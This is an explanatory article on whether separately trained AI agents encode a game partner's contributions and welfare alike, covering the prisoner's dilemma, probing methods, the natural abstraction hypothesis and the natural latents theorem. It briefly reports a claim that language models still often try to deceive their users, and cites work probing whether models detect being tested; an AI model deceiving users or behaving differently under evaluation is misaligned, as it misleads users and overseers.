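# Convergence of social representations across independently trained agents

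## What would it mean for separately trained agents to encode a partner in the same way?

Convergence of social representations is the possible tendency of artificial agents that have had no contact with each other to store facts about their partners in similar ways. An agent here is a computer system trained to act on what it observes. An agent that deals with the same partner many times usually does better if it keeps track of things like how much the partner has contributed to a joint effort or how well the partner is doing. The question is whether agents trained separately, from different random starts and with different designs, keep track of these things in similar ways, and what should count as similar.

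### Agents, networks and seeds

Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent takes an action, the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high total reward become more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A neural network, which is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic operations, computes the policy. Training adjusts the network's constants, called weights, so nobody writes the policy by hand.

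When a network processes an input, each of its units (artificial neurons) has a number called its activation. Researchers usually write the activations of one layer as a vector, a list of numbers that also gives a direction in an abstract space (Quanta Magazine, *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026). The vector at a given moment is the network's internal state. A recurrent network feeds its internal state at one step back in at the next, so the state can carry a memory of the past. A transformer, the design behind most language models, instead processes the whole sequence of inputs so far. Such a design is called an architecture, and two networks can share one while differing in every learned weight.

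Training also involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the actions the agent tries. A single number, the seed, fixes these choices, so two seeds give two independent runs of the same training procedure. In reinforcement learning, the seed can matter a great deal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Henderson and colleagues changed only the seed and got learning curves that did not overlap.

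### A game with a partner

The standard small test of cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and receive these payoffs, the agent's first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in the computer tournaments he ran around 1980, and the language models in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) play for the same 5, 3, 1 and 0. An agent gains by defecting whatever its partner does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. The partner faces the same choice, so if both follow their own interest, each gets 1 when they could have had 3. A social dilemma is a game like this, in which each player gains by contributing less,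 though all do better if all contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that only the order of the four payoffs matters for a single round. For repeated play, theorists usually add that steady cooperation must earn at least as much as taking turns exploiting each other, which it does here, with 3 per round against an average of 2.5.

In a repeated game, a player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, scored highest in both of Axelrod's tournaments, the second time in a field of 63. Any agent that plays this way has to retain some information about its partner between rounds.

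Two candidates for that something matter most in what follows. *Contribution history* is a summary of how much the partner has contributed so far, which in this game means the number or share of rounds in which the partner cooperated. *Partner welfare* is how well the partner is doing, measured as the partner's payoff so far or the payoff it can expect. They are easy to run together, but four rounds are enough to pull them apart:

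| Round | Agent | Partner | Partner's payoff | Partner's cooperations so far | Partner's total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 |
| 2 | D | C | 0 | 2 of 2 | 3 |
| 3 | D | C | 0 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| 4 | C | D | 5 | 3 of 4 | 8 |

After three rounds, the partner has a perfect record of cooperation but only 3 points, whereas mutual cooperation would have earned it 9. In the fourth round it defects, which worsens its record but more than doubles its total.

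Whether the partner's contribution and welfare can be distinguished depends on how the two players' moves are related. Let *a* be 1 if the agent cooperates in a round and 0 if it defects, and let *b* be the same for the partner. The partner's payoff for the round is then 1 + 4*a* − *b* − *ab*. For a fixed move by the agent, cooperating lowers the partner's payoff by 1 or 2 points, so contribution and welfare move in opposite directions. But if the players always match each other's moves, so that *a* = *b*, the partner gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and the two variables increase together. Agents that have learned to reciprocate will mostly produce matching rounds, from which experimenters can't tell which of the two variables an agent stores.

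### Three toy agents

Suppose three invented agents each observe their partner's last two moves and nothing else. There are four possible histories, written with the earlier move first, and each agent stores them differently:

| Partner's last two moves | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** (number of cooperations) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent B** (last move only) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
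| **Agent C** (each move in its own unit) | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

All three agents can play reciprocally. Agent A can cooperate unless its count is zero, a forgiving rule that retaliates only after two defections in a row. Agent B can cooperate when its number is 1, which is tit for tat. Agent C can follow either rule, because the sum of its two units is A's count and its second unit is B's number. But A and B cannot follow each other's rules. A is in the same state after CD and after DC, so it cannot copy the last move. B is in the same state after CD and after DD, so it cannot wait for a second defection before it retaliates.

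A memory of two moves is small but not artificial. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a strategy called "memory-two bilateral reciprocity", which researchers discovered through multi-agent reinforcement learning.

An observer would learn very little about these agents by watching them play. A's rule and B's rule give the same action after CC, DC and DD, and differ only after CD, so A and B behave identically against a partner that never defects straight after cooperating. If agent C plays tit for tat, no partner could distinguish it from B. Finding out what an agent stores requires examining its internal state.

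### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A researcher who looks inside trained agents for a social variable, such as contribution history, may be asking any of these:

1. Is the variable present in one agent?
2. Does the agent use it?
3. Is it present in every run?
4. Do all the runs encode it alike?

A variable is present in an agent if one can read it from the agent's internal state, usually with a probe, a simple model trained for that purpose. The number of cooperations is present in A, and also in C, where one can get it by addition. It is only partly present in B, because a stored 1 could mean one cooperation or two.

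An agent can encode information about its partner without using it. If agent C plays tit for tat, it stores the partner's earlier move but never acts on it. A probe would easily find that move, but erasing it would not change C's play. Nor does a weak response to the partner show that an agent holds no information about the partner. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measured reciprocity in five language models as how much more often a model cooperated after its partner had cooperated than after its partner had defected. In all five, the model's own previous move made a larger difference than the partner's. That result concerns what drives the choice, and the paper states explicitly that it does not show that partner information is absent.

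A variable that one agent stores and uses may not appear in another agent trained from a different random seed, even if the two perform equally well. The classic demonstration is *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), which trained four image-recognition networks of the same architecture from different random starts. Their accuracies were nearly equal, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The paper then matched each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activations correlated with it best. In the first layer, the best matches had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features had an almost perfect counterpart in the other network and others had no close counterpart in any single unit.

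Now suppose the agent from every run does encode the number of cooperations. Some agents might still resemble agent A, with the count on a single axis, and others agent C, with the count spread over two units that also keep CD and DC apart. Whether these are one encoding or two depends on which differences are ignored. The order of units within a layer has to be ignored because it is arbitrary. Swapping C's two units, along with their outgoing connections, doesn't change what the agent does. Comparing the first unit of one network with the first unit of another is therefore meaningless. Researchers more often ask whether two networks place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart, which a researcher quoted by Quanta Magazine calls "measuring the similarity of similarities".

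Beyond that point, researchers can choose how strict a test of likeness to use. Li and colleagues found that groups of units in different networks covered the same low-dimensional subspaces but that the individual directions within them differed, so the networks agree by one standard but not by a stricter one. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank such tests by strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. They argue that published disagreements about convergence arise partly because different groups applied different tests. A claim that agents encode a partner "in the same way" therefore needs to specify the test used.

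Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because an agent's own actions select the experience it learns from, whereas the four image networks learned from one fixed dataset. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a constructed case in which this keeps an agent from finding a better policy. The network has too little room to keep all its features separate. Errors about an action the agent rarely takes add little to the loss, so the best encoding for the current policy blurs the features that would have shown that action to be better, and the agent keeps its current policy.

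Shi and colleagues work out what such feedback implies for agreement between seeds. In their simplified model, each run settles on one of two policies, depending on where it started, and each policy has its own encoding. If a run starts on the side of the first policy with probability *q*, two independent runs end with matching encodings with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is ½ when *q* = ½. The model assumes that the encoding always fits the current policy's data as well as possible, which real training will not quite achieve, but the implication for social dilemmas is plausible. A run that settles into mutual defection will produce few of the histories that are common in a cooperative run, so training may put little pressure on it to encode them the same way.

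### Why people ask, and what is known

A natural abstraction is a concept that a wide range of learners would form because of how the world is structured. People ask whether moral concepts are natural abstractions because the answer could matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. According to the introductory site AISafety.info, if a target such as "niceness" were a natural abstraction with a simple representation in most advanced systems, alignment could come down to finding that representation and building a goal from it. The site adds that nobody knows whether the hypothesis is true. Fairness and reciprocity depend largely on who contributed and who gained, so contribution history and partner welfare are modest, testable places to start.

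No known study has trained agents separately on a social dilemma and then compared how their internal states encode a partner's contributions or welfare. Several come close in different ways.

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal states of 23 language models in all 276 possible pairs, including each model paired with itself. The pairs also played several games, including a public goods game, which is a social dilemma. More similar pairs cooperated better. In a word-guessing game, correct guesses rose by about 66% from the least to the most similar pairs. But the study measured similarity on encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and trivia-style questions, none of which included a partner or a history of play. Two models that represent such text similarly could still encode a defecting partner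 quite differently.

*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) examines the internal states of small reinforcement learning agents that have partners, and uses the statistical dependence between those states to identify which agents share a reward. But those agents trained together in one run, whereas convergence is a similarity between agents trained in separate runs. Correlated activity between interacting agents is synchrony, which can arise even when their encodings differ, because each agent is responding to what the other has just done.

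The game in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match. Agents play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds, half the time against another learner and half the time against a fixed strategy drawn at random. They are not told which partner they have, so they must infer it from the moves. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate. When the researchers instead revealed the partner's identity at the start, or removed the fixed strategies from the mix, the agents ended in mutual defection. The networks must therefore encode and use something about the partner's past, though not necessarily its contribution history. Weis and colleagues report results over ten seeds, but they compare only behaviour and reward across them. The ten networks could cooperate equally often even if some kept a running count of the partner's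 moves and the rest stored only the last move.

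## Why is finding a variable in one agent not enough to call it natural?

If a probe decoded contribution history from one of the ten networks that Weis and colleagues trained, the finding would describe only that network. Calling contribution history a natural abstraction is a claim about a much larger class of learners, most of which nobody has built.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed the hypothesis in a series of posts. It starts from the fact that most of the detail in a physical system makes no predictable difference to anything far away, because noise in between wipes it out. What survives often fits in a short summary. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox one needs only the gear's angle of rotation. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth splits the hypothesis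 into three claims:

1. *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits in a summary much smaller than the system.
2. *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. *Convergence*: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth regards the first two as empirical and the third, convergence, as more mathematical, to be settled with theorems where possible. The natural latents theorem is a later attempt at this. The post still proposes testing convergence by training a predictor or agent in a simulated environment whose abstractions are already known, then looking for those abstractions inside the trained system. A social dilemma suits this test well because the experimenter writes the rules and has a full record of what every partner did.

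The hypothesis is mainly about what Wentworth calls the "inputs to human values", the things people care about, such as trees or other people. An earlier post, *Alignment By Default* (2020), went further and argued that "human" is a natural abstraction just as "tree" is, and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple embedding of human values, meaning a simple way to locate those values inside the network. Wentworth later said the figure was meant for the inputs, raised it to at least 85%, and called the naturalness of the values themselves more uncertain.

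Two agents could share a concept but value opposite things. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the partner's total score is an input. Both agents might track it closely, one to help the partner and the other to judge how long it can exploit the partner before the partner stops cooperating.

### The argument in premises

The case against generalising from one agent is short:

1. A variable is a natural abstraction only if a wide range of learners would form and use it.
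2. A successful probe shows that one trained network carries information about the variable.
3. What one network carries does not settle what a wide range of learners would form, or what they would use.
4. So a successful probe on one network does not establish that the variable is natural.

Wentworth's own argument about trees draws on evidence from more than one system. *Alignment By Default* cites simple embeddings of "tree" across a reasonable variety of architectures and datasets, and concludes from this variety that no special property of one system can explain them.

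A theoretical argument could in principle replace the extra runs. If no agent can score well in some game without tracking its partner's last move, then every high-scoring agent tracks it, including those nobody has examined. But then the theory supports the general claim, and the probe only checks it.

### When the probe does the work

Premise 2 is also weaker than it looks, because a probe is itself a trained model and may learn to compute a variable that the network never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if an encoding loses no information, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

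Their remedy is the control task, which keeps the same inputs and possible answers but makes the correct answers random. They tested it on ELMo, a language model, with probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. In the control version, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the tags. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

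| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network does nearly as well on random answers, so its score is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Ranking layers or agents by decodability alone can therefore put them in the wrong order.

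The obvious control task for a social variable gives each distinct partner history a random label, but this is nearly useless in a very small game. Agent C from the previous section keeps the partner's last two moves in two units, so it has four possible states, and there are 16 ways to label them "yes" or "no". A linear probe can fit 14 of these labellings perfectly, failing only on "the two moves were the same" and "the two moves were different". If C kept four moves in four units, a linear probe could fit only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible labellings, or just under 3%. A probe's success therefore starts to be informative only when the histories are long and varied.

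Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need a baseline but object to control tasks. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the task is unlike natural language, and the best model for it is one that only memorises. The method has lasted, though, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy.

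### When the inputs do the work

Selectivity doesn't show that an agent learned to represent a variable if the variable was already in its observations. Suppose the game displays the partner's running total every round. A linear probe could then recover the total from almost any network, including one with random weights. The probe would also be selective, because random labels are harder to fit than a displayed number. The usual check is to run the same probe on untrained networks.

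A probe can also succeed by reading something that is only correlated with the variable. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gets 3 or 5 points when its partner cooperates and 0 or 1 when its partner defects. A probe could therefore recover the partner's contributions from a network that stored only its own rewards.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found something similar in research on whether language models can detect that someone is testing them. Researchers usually subtract the average activations on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts that announce a test, then check how well the resulting direction sorts new examples. But the standard examples also differ in style, since one class consists of synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests. Directions built to carry no information about testing still recovered a substantial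 part of the published scores.

Noël also varied the wording of the prompts while keeping the task text fixed. Across four models of different sizes from one family, the correlation between score and model size ranged from +0.94 to −0.82 depending on the wording, and only 0.8% of the variance in the score was due to the model. Within a single model, directions from different wordings were on average about 68 degrees apart. This kind of error can also make agents appear to disagree when they don't. Two laboratories that built a "cooperation" direction from different sets of partner histories might get different directions from the same agent, and then report that agents disagree.

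### How many runs are enough?

Even with a sound probe, the one run that researchers examined may be unusual. Let *p* be the share of all runs of a training recipe that would learn the variable. The chance that *n* independent runs all learn it is *pⁿ*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the lower 95% confidence bound on *p*, which is 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs that learned the variable | Lower 95% bound on the share of all runs |
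|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

A variable found in the only run examined could be one that just one run in twenty learns. Finding it in ten out of ten runs is far better evidence, though a quarter of runs could still fail to learn it.

These bounds apply only if the researchers chose the runs before looking inside them. If only 5% of runs learn a particular variable, someone who searches 20 networks has a 64% chance of finding it in at least one. If they then published a paper describing only that network, readers could not tell whether it was typical.

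The bounds also apply only to the recipe that produced the runs. Ten seeds of one recurrent network give ten samples of that recipe but only one sample of the possible designs. With three designs and ten seeds of each, the sample size for designs is three, so the bound for designs is 37% even if every run succeeds. That is probably generous, because it assumes the three designs are a random sample, and researchers tend to pick popular designs that have a lot in common.

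A researcher who already has good reason to think that similar networks learn similar things can fairly conclude more from one run. But most of the support then comes from that prior reason, and it is risky to assume too much, since Li and colleagues' image networks matched in accuracy but only partly in their features.

### Would convergence be enough?

Jan Kulveit argues in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) that even if every run learned the same concept, this would not show that the concept is natural in Wentworth's sense. Kulveit compares learning to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to move fast through water, but that shape also depends on having a spine. Squid hunt in the same sea without a spine and look nothing like sharks. Similarly, Kulveit expects learners to reach the same abstractions when they have similar data, pressures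 and aims, and when few good solutions exist. The agreement may be real and useful but still break when one of those conditions changes.

In Kulveit's main example, from image recognition, standard classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples, but adding a faint pattern that people barely notice makes the classifier confidently report a toaster. Fort and a colleague trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, and the changes that then fooled them made sense to people. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, for example, the attack coloured it green and added spikes. The human-like concept therefore depended on how the classifier was designed, and agreement on ordinary photographs had hidden the difference between the standard classifiers' concepts and people's.

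In a social dilemma, independently trained agents could all learn the same variable because the experimenters picked the same partners for all of them. Suppose every training partner cooperates at its own fixed rate. The share of rounds in which a partner has cooperated then predicts its next move very well, and agents trained from ten different seeds may all learn to store it. If every partner instead plays tit for tat, a partner's next move depends only on the agent's own last move, so the partner's record adds nothing to the prediction.

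*Abstractions are not Natural* makes a similar point using a game on a six-by-six pixel grid. One agent scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, the other for making the outer rim white and the inner square black. If both must keep their programs short, the first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". Their concepts differ because of their goals, since both agents see the same world.

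Wentworth's reply there accepts part of this and makes the hypothesis easier to refute. He agrees that the agents need to share most of their environment. But if agents failed to converge under different goals or pressures, that would be among the clearest evidence against the hypothesis, provided that the goals reward general-purpose capabilities and the agents attain them. Agents in small games rarely meet that condition, so their disagreement would be weaker evidence against the broad hypothesis than it might seem, and their agreement is modest support for it.

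Another commenter changed the pixel game by putting both agents on the same board. Each agent then has a reason to learn the other's concepts, because it has to predict what the other will do. A partner's goals are part of an agent's environment, so an agent whose partner pursues points may come to track the partner's welfare without any reward for improving it.

One reader of Kulveit's post objected that the line between the two hypotheses was unclear, and argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to save time and memory, are close to universal. The reader said that if agents have to share more than these pressures before they agree, the claim loses the strength that made it interesting. It seems right to test a social variable by whether agents agree on it when they share only these pressures. Agreement across seeds is some evidence that the variable is natural, but agreement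 that survives a change of reward, partners and architecture is much stronger evidence.

### From a strategic variable to a moral concept

A concept of fairness requires not only a record of contributions but also a comparison between people and a standard for what each is owed. There are several such standards, and researchers cannot always distinguish them using the usual game.

In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, the partner's payoff minus the agent's payoff is 5(*a* − *b*) in each round, where *a* and *b* are 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Over a whole game, the gap in points is therefore five times the gap in cooperations. In the four-round example, the agent cooperated twice and the partner three times, and the agent finished with 13 points to the partner's 8. An agent that cared about equal payoffs would make the same complaints in every history as one that cared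 about equal contributions. To separate the two standards, an experiment needs an unequal game, such as one where one player gives up more points by cooperating than the other does.

Concern for others also requires the agent to treat the partner's welfare as a reason to act, not only as a guide to the partner's next move. The last round of a game with a known end is a useful test, because cooperating then loses the agent points and can't bring any later benefit, though an agent might still cooperate out of habit.

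A comment on Wentworth's 2021 post gives another reason to doubt that such concepts would converge. The commenter argued that a concept can be recovered as a natural abstraction only if it depends mostly on the thing it describes, and not on the history of those who use it. This condition is more plausibly met by "trees" than by "justice". The commenter added that there may be natural game-theoretic concepts related to justice, but that human ideas of justice probably also depend on social instincts, which are complex and shaped in large part by accidents of evolution.

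Wentworth answered that values help determine which abstractions a mind uses but not which ones are available. An alien who did not care about anything on Earth's surface would probably have no concept of trees, much like an alien who had never observed Earth. On this view, an agent with no use for fairness could lack the concept even if fairness were natural. This makes the claim that fairness is natural harder to test, because failing to find the concept in selfish agents would be only weak evidence against it.

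People who have thought about natural abstractions disagree about whether "good" is one. The reader who called the relevant pressures near-universal guessed that "good" as humans know it is not natural, though it might be for a system whose job is to predict humans. Another commenter on Kulveit's post thought that "good" would converge among intelligent social animals living in large groups of mostly unrelated members, but perhaps not among intelligent hive insects. A third replied that moral instincts and moral concepts are separate, since humans have concepts of both egoism and altruism without being fully egoistic or fully altruistic.

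### Discovery or selection?

The most favourable result would be that agents of many designs, trained with different rewards, all encode something like fairness and act on it. A moral realist, who holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, could call this a discovery. When mathematicians who have never met prove the same theorem, the natural explanation is that the theorem is true.

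In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), the AI safety researcher davidad takes roughly this view of language models, proposing that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models learned a natural abstraction of Good and stopped merely mirroring human values. davidad suggests this happened because the most efficient way to gain strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. davidad was returning to an older belief, and in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* recalls losing confidence in it after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, which suggested that strategic skill could develop without wisdom.

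The other speaker in the dialogue thinks neither humans nor language models have found any such abstraction. On this view, anyone who had found it should be able to say, for example, which constitutions are better than others, but language models give contradictory answers that depend heavily on the prompt. davidad concedes that models still often try to deceive their users, but compares them to a student who understands calculus and makes mistakes in the exam.

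An anti-realist can accept the same imagined result and explain it by selection. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that undermines them. A parallel argument applies to training. If fair dealing keeps partners cooperating, reward will favour an encoding of fairness whether or not there are any moral truths.

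Selection also favoured the ability to count, and few people think this debunks arithmetic. The anti-realist can answer that counting predators helps an animal only if the count is right, while fairness helps whether or not it is morally required. Some realists would reject that contrast. If moral facts are partly facts about what lets people live together well, what helps in a social dilemma is connected to what is right.

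Both sides can predict the favourable result, so it would do little to decide between them. Agreement among agents that never benefited from fairness would be more informative, because selection would then be a weaker explanation for it. For alignment, the metaphysical question may matter less than Kulveit's question. A concept that humans and AI systems share in ordinary cases but stop sharing under strong optimisation would be dangerous to rely on, even if moral realism were true.

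### Natural but encoded differently

Even if two agents' internal states look different, a defender of naturalness can reasonably argue that they may encode the same natural variable in different ways, just as people can write the same number in decimal or binary.

Commenters on Kulveit's post had a version of this dispute. One argued that natural concepts require a natural space in which to measure similarity, since colours that are close together when described by red, green and blue components are often far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. Another replied with an example in which points are drawn from two sources and then put through a smooth, reversible distortion. The distortion changes the geometry so that the visible clusters disappear, but one can still work out that there were two sources and make a decent guess about which one produced each point.

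For a variable to be natural, what one agent encodes about its partner must be translatable into what another encodes, but the two agents need not place the same histories at the same distances. Under a strict comparison of distances, agents A and C would disagree, since only C distinguishes CD from DC. But C's state can be translated into A's count, so both have the concept. Agent B fails even the weaker requirement, because it stores only the last move and no translation can recover the count from that.

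The translator needs limits, for the same reason that probes do. An agent might store one number, adding 1 for cooperation in the second of two rounds and ½ for cooperation in the first. The histories CC, DC, CD and DD would then become 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. A flexible translator could turn these into the correct counts of 2, 1, 1 and 0, but a linear one could not. It is debatable whether such an agent has the concept of a count or the translator supplies it. A reasonable test would fit a simple translator on some histories, try it on others, and compare the results with those for random labels and untrained networks.

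The same example raises a problem for Wentworth's stronger claim that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. On this view, a mind may have or lack the concept of a tree, but no other natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to "tree". Summaries of a partner's record don't obviously form a discrete set. Let *λ* be the factor by which an agent discounts each earlier move. At *λ* = 0 it keeps only the last move, as B does, and at *λ* = 1 it keeps the full count, as A does. Every value in between also gives a usable summary.

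A commenter on the 2021 post objected that concepts should vary continuously with a system's values, algorithms and training. Wentworth replied that different clustering methods produce slightly different boundaries but still give one of a few groupings. For contribution history, researchers could check this by estimating *λ* in many separate runs. Estimates bunched around a few points would support Wentworth. If they were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the agents would share a family of summaries but no single concept.

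## When does theory predict that independent learners will share a variable?

Agents may have little freedom in how steeply they discount a partner's earlier moves. If the training partners' behavior makes one summary of their past moves more useful than any other, agents trained separately should tend to learn that summary. Several mathematical results give conditions for this. Some concern the *content* of an agent's internal state, meaning which facts about the partner can be inferred from it, and others concern its *format*, meaning how the network represents those facts in its activations.

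### The natural latents theorem

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same environment. Each explains its observations with a latent variable, a quantity it infers rather than observes directly. Their latents may be quite different. Their theorem gives the conditions under which Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew Bob's could work out hers.

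The observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, which in a repeated game could be the partner's moves in the first and second halves. There are three conditions:

- *Agreement on observables*: Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation*: given the latent Λ, neither half carries any further information about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
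- *Redundancy*: either half alone is enough to work out the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Alice and Bob must agree on observables, and both of their latents must satisfy mediation. If Alice's latent also satisfies redundancy, it is a function of Bob's latent, whichever mediating latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

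When the conditions hold exactly, one can compute Alice's latent from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two computed values are also independent. But these values are always equal, so they can be independent only if Bob's latent leaves no uncertainty about them. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's.

Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if each half alone determines it.

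The theorem still holds approximately when mediation and redundancy hold only approximately. If the errors in the two conditions are ε_med and ε_red bits, knowing Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same fact.

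### Steady partners and changeable ones

Suppose a partner is either generous, cooperating in 80% of rounds, or mean, cooperating in 20%. The two types are equally likely, and each move is independent of everything else in the game. Given the type, the halves are independent, so mediation holds exactly. How nearly redundancy holds depends on the length of the game:

| Rounds in each half | Uncertainty about the type after seeing one half | Theorem's bound |
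|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 bits | 1.44 bits |
| 5 | 0.24 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 10 | 0.065 bits | 0.13 bits |
| 20 | 0.006 bits | 0.011 bits |

The type contains only one bit of information, so the bound is vacuous for a two-round game. With 20 rounds in each half, any agent must encode the type almost perfectly if it predicts this partner correctly and its latent variable accounts for everything the two halves have in common.

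The natural latent here is the partner's type, and the partner's record is only evidence about it. The exact number of cooperations in the first half is not natural, because the second half reveals it only roughly. The partner's points so far are not natural either, and they also depend on the agent's own moves. The theorem therefore gives more reason to expect agents to share a variable for how generous the partner is than one for how much the partner has given. An experimenter who probes only for the running total could miss the variable that agents have most reason to share. If both players behave steadily, the partner's average payoff per round will be similar in both halves, so this measure of partner welfare could also be approximately natural.

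Now suppose the partner has no fixed type but repeats its previous move with probability 0.9. Alice's latent could be the last move before half-time, and Bob's could be the first move after it. Both satisfy mediation, but they differ one time in ten. Knowing one leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other, and watching another thousand rounds doesn't reduce this. Redundancy therefore fails, and two agents with perfect predictions can have different latents. If the partner drew a new disposition at random after every move, the two halves would share no information and the only natural latent would be empty.

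Wentworth and Lorell describe a process that preserves one component over a long stretch and scrambles another. Only the preserved component is approximately natural. A partner's lasting generosity would qualify, but its mood in a particular round would not.

### When predictions differ slightly

The guarantee can fail if Alice and Bob only nearly agree on observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which one agent is almost certain that a channel delivers a million-bit message intact, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, but one agent's natural latent contains the entire message and the other's is empty.

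A commenter objected that these two agents "legitimately live in very epistemically different worlds" and that slightly different training sets would probably not produce such a pair. That seems right for agents that learn from a common dataset, but it applies less to reinforcement learning, where runs that settle into different ways of playing see different histories.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the agreement result to models with many latents. Suppose partners come from several groups, each with its own typical generosity. This generosity affects every member's moves, while a partner's quirks affect only that partner's moves. Condensation favours models that attach each piece of information to exactly the observations it affects. If two models do this perfectly, each latent in one, taken together with the broader latents above it, is equivalent to its counterpart in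 the other. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* shows that the natural latents theorem is the special case with a single latent.

### What an agent needs in order to act

The theorem applies to agents that predict everything their partner does. An agent trained for reward can ignore any fact about its partner that doesn't affect its best reply. A summary is a sufficient statistic for a purpose if it keeps everything relevant to that purpose.

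Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, prove that against a partner who reacts only to a player's last *n* moves, the player always has a best reply that depends only on those same *n* moves, so the player gains nothing by tracking what the partner ignores. For instance, if every partner plays tit for tat, an agent does best in a long game by always cooperating, and it needs no record of the partner. Toy agent A's count and agent B's record of the last move would both be useless.

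This changes if partners differ. Suppose each partner always answers cooperation with cooperation, and forgives a defection with a fixed probability *g* of its own. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent's average payoff per round is:

| Agent's play | Payoff per round | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | *g* is below 1/3 |
| Alternate | (5 + 3*g*)/2 | *g* is between 1/3 and 3/5 |
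| Always defect | 1 + 4*g* | *g* is above 3/5 |

Glynatsi and colleagues give the corresponding cut-off for a simpler game in which cooperating costs *c* and gives the other player *b*. Full cooperation is a best reply to such a partner only if *g* is at most 1 − *c*/*b*.

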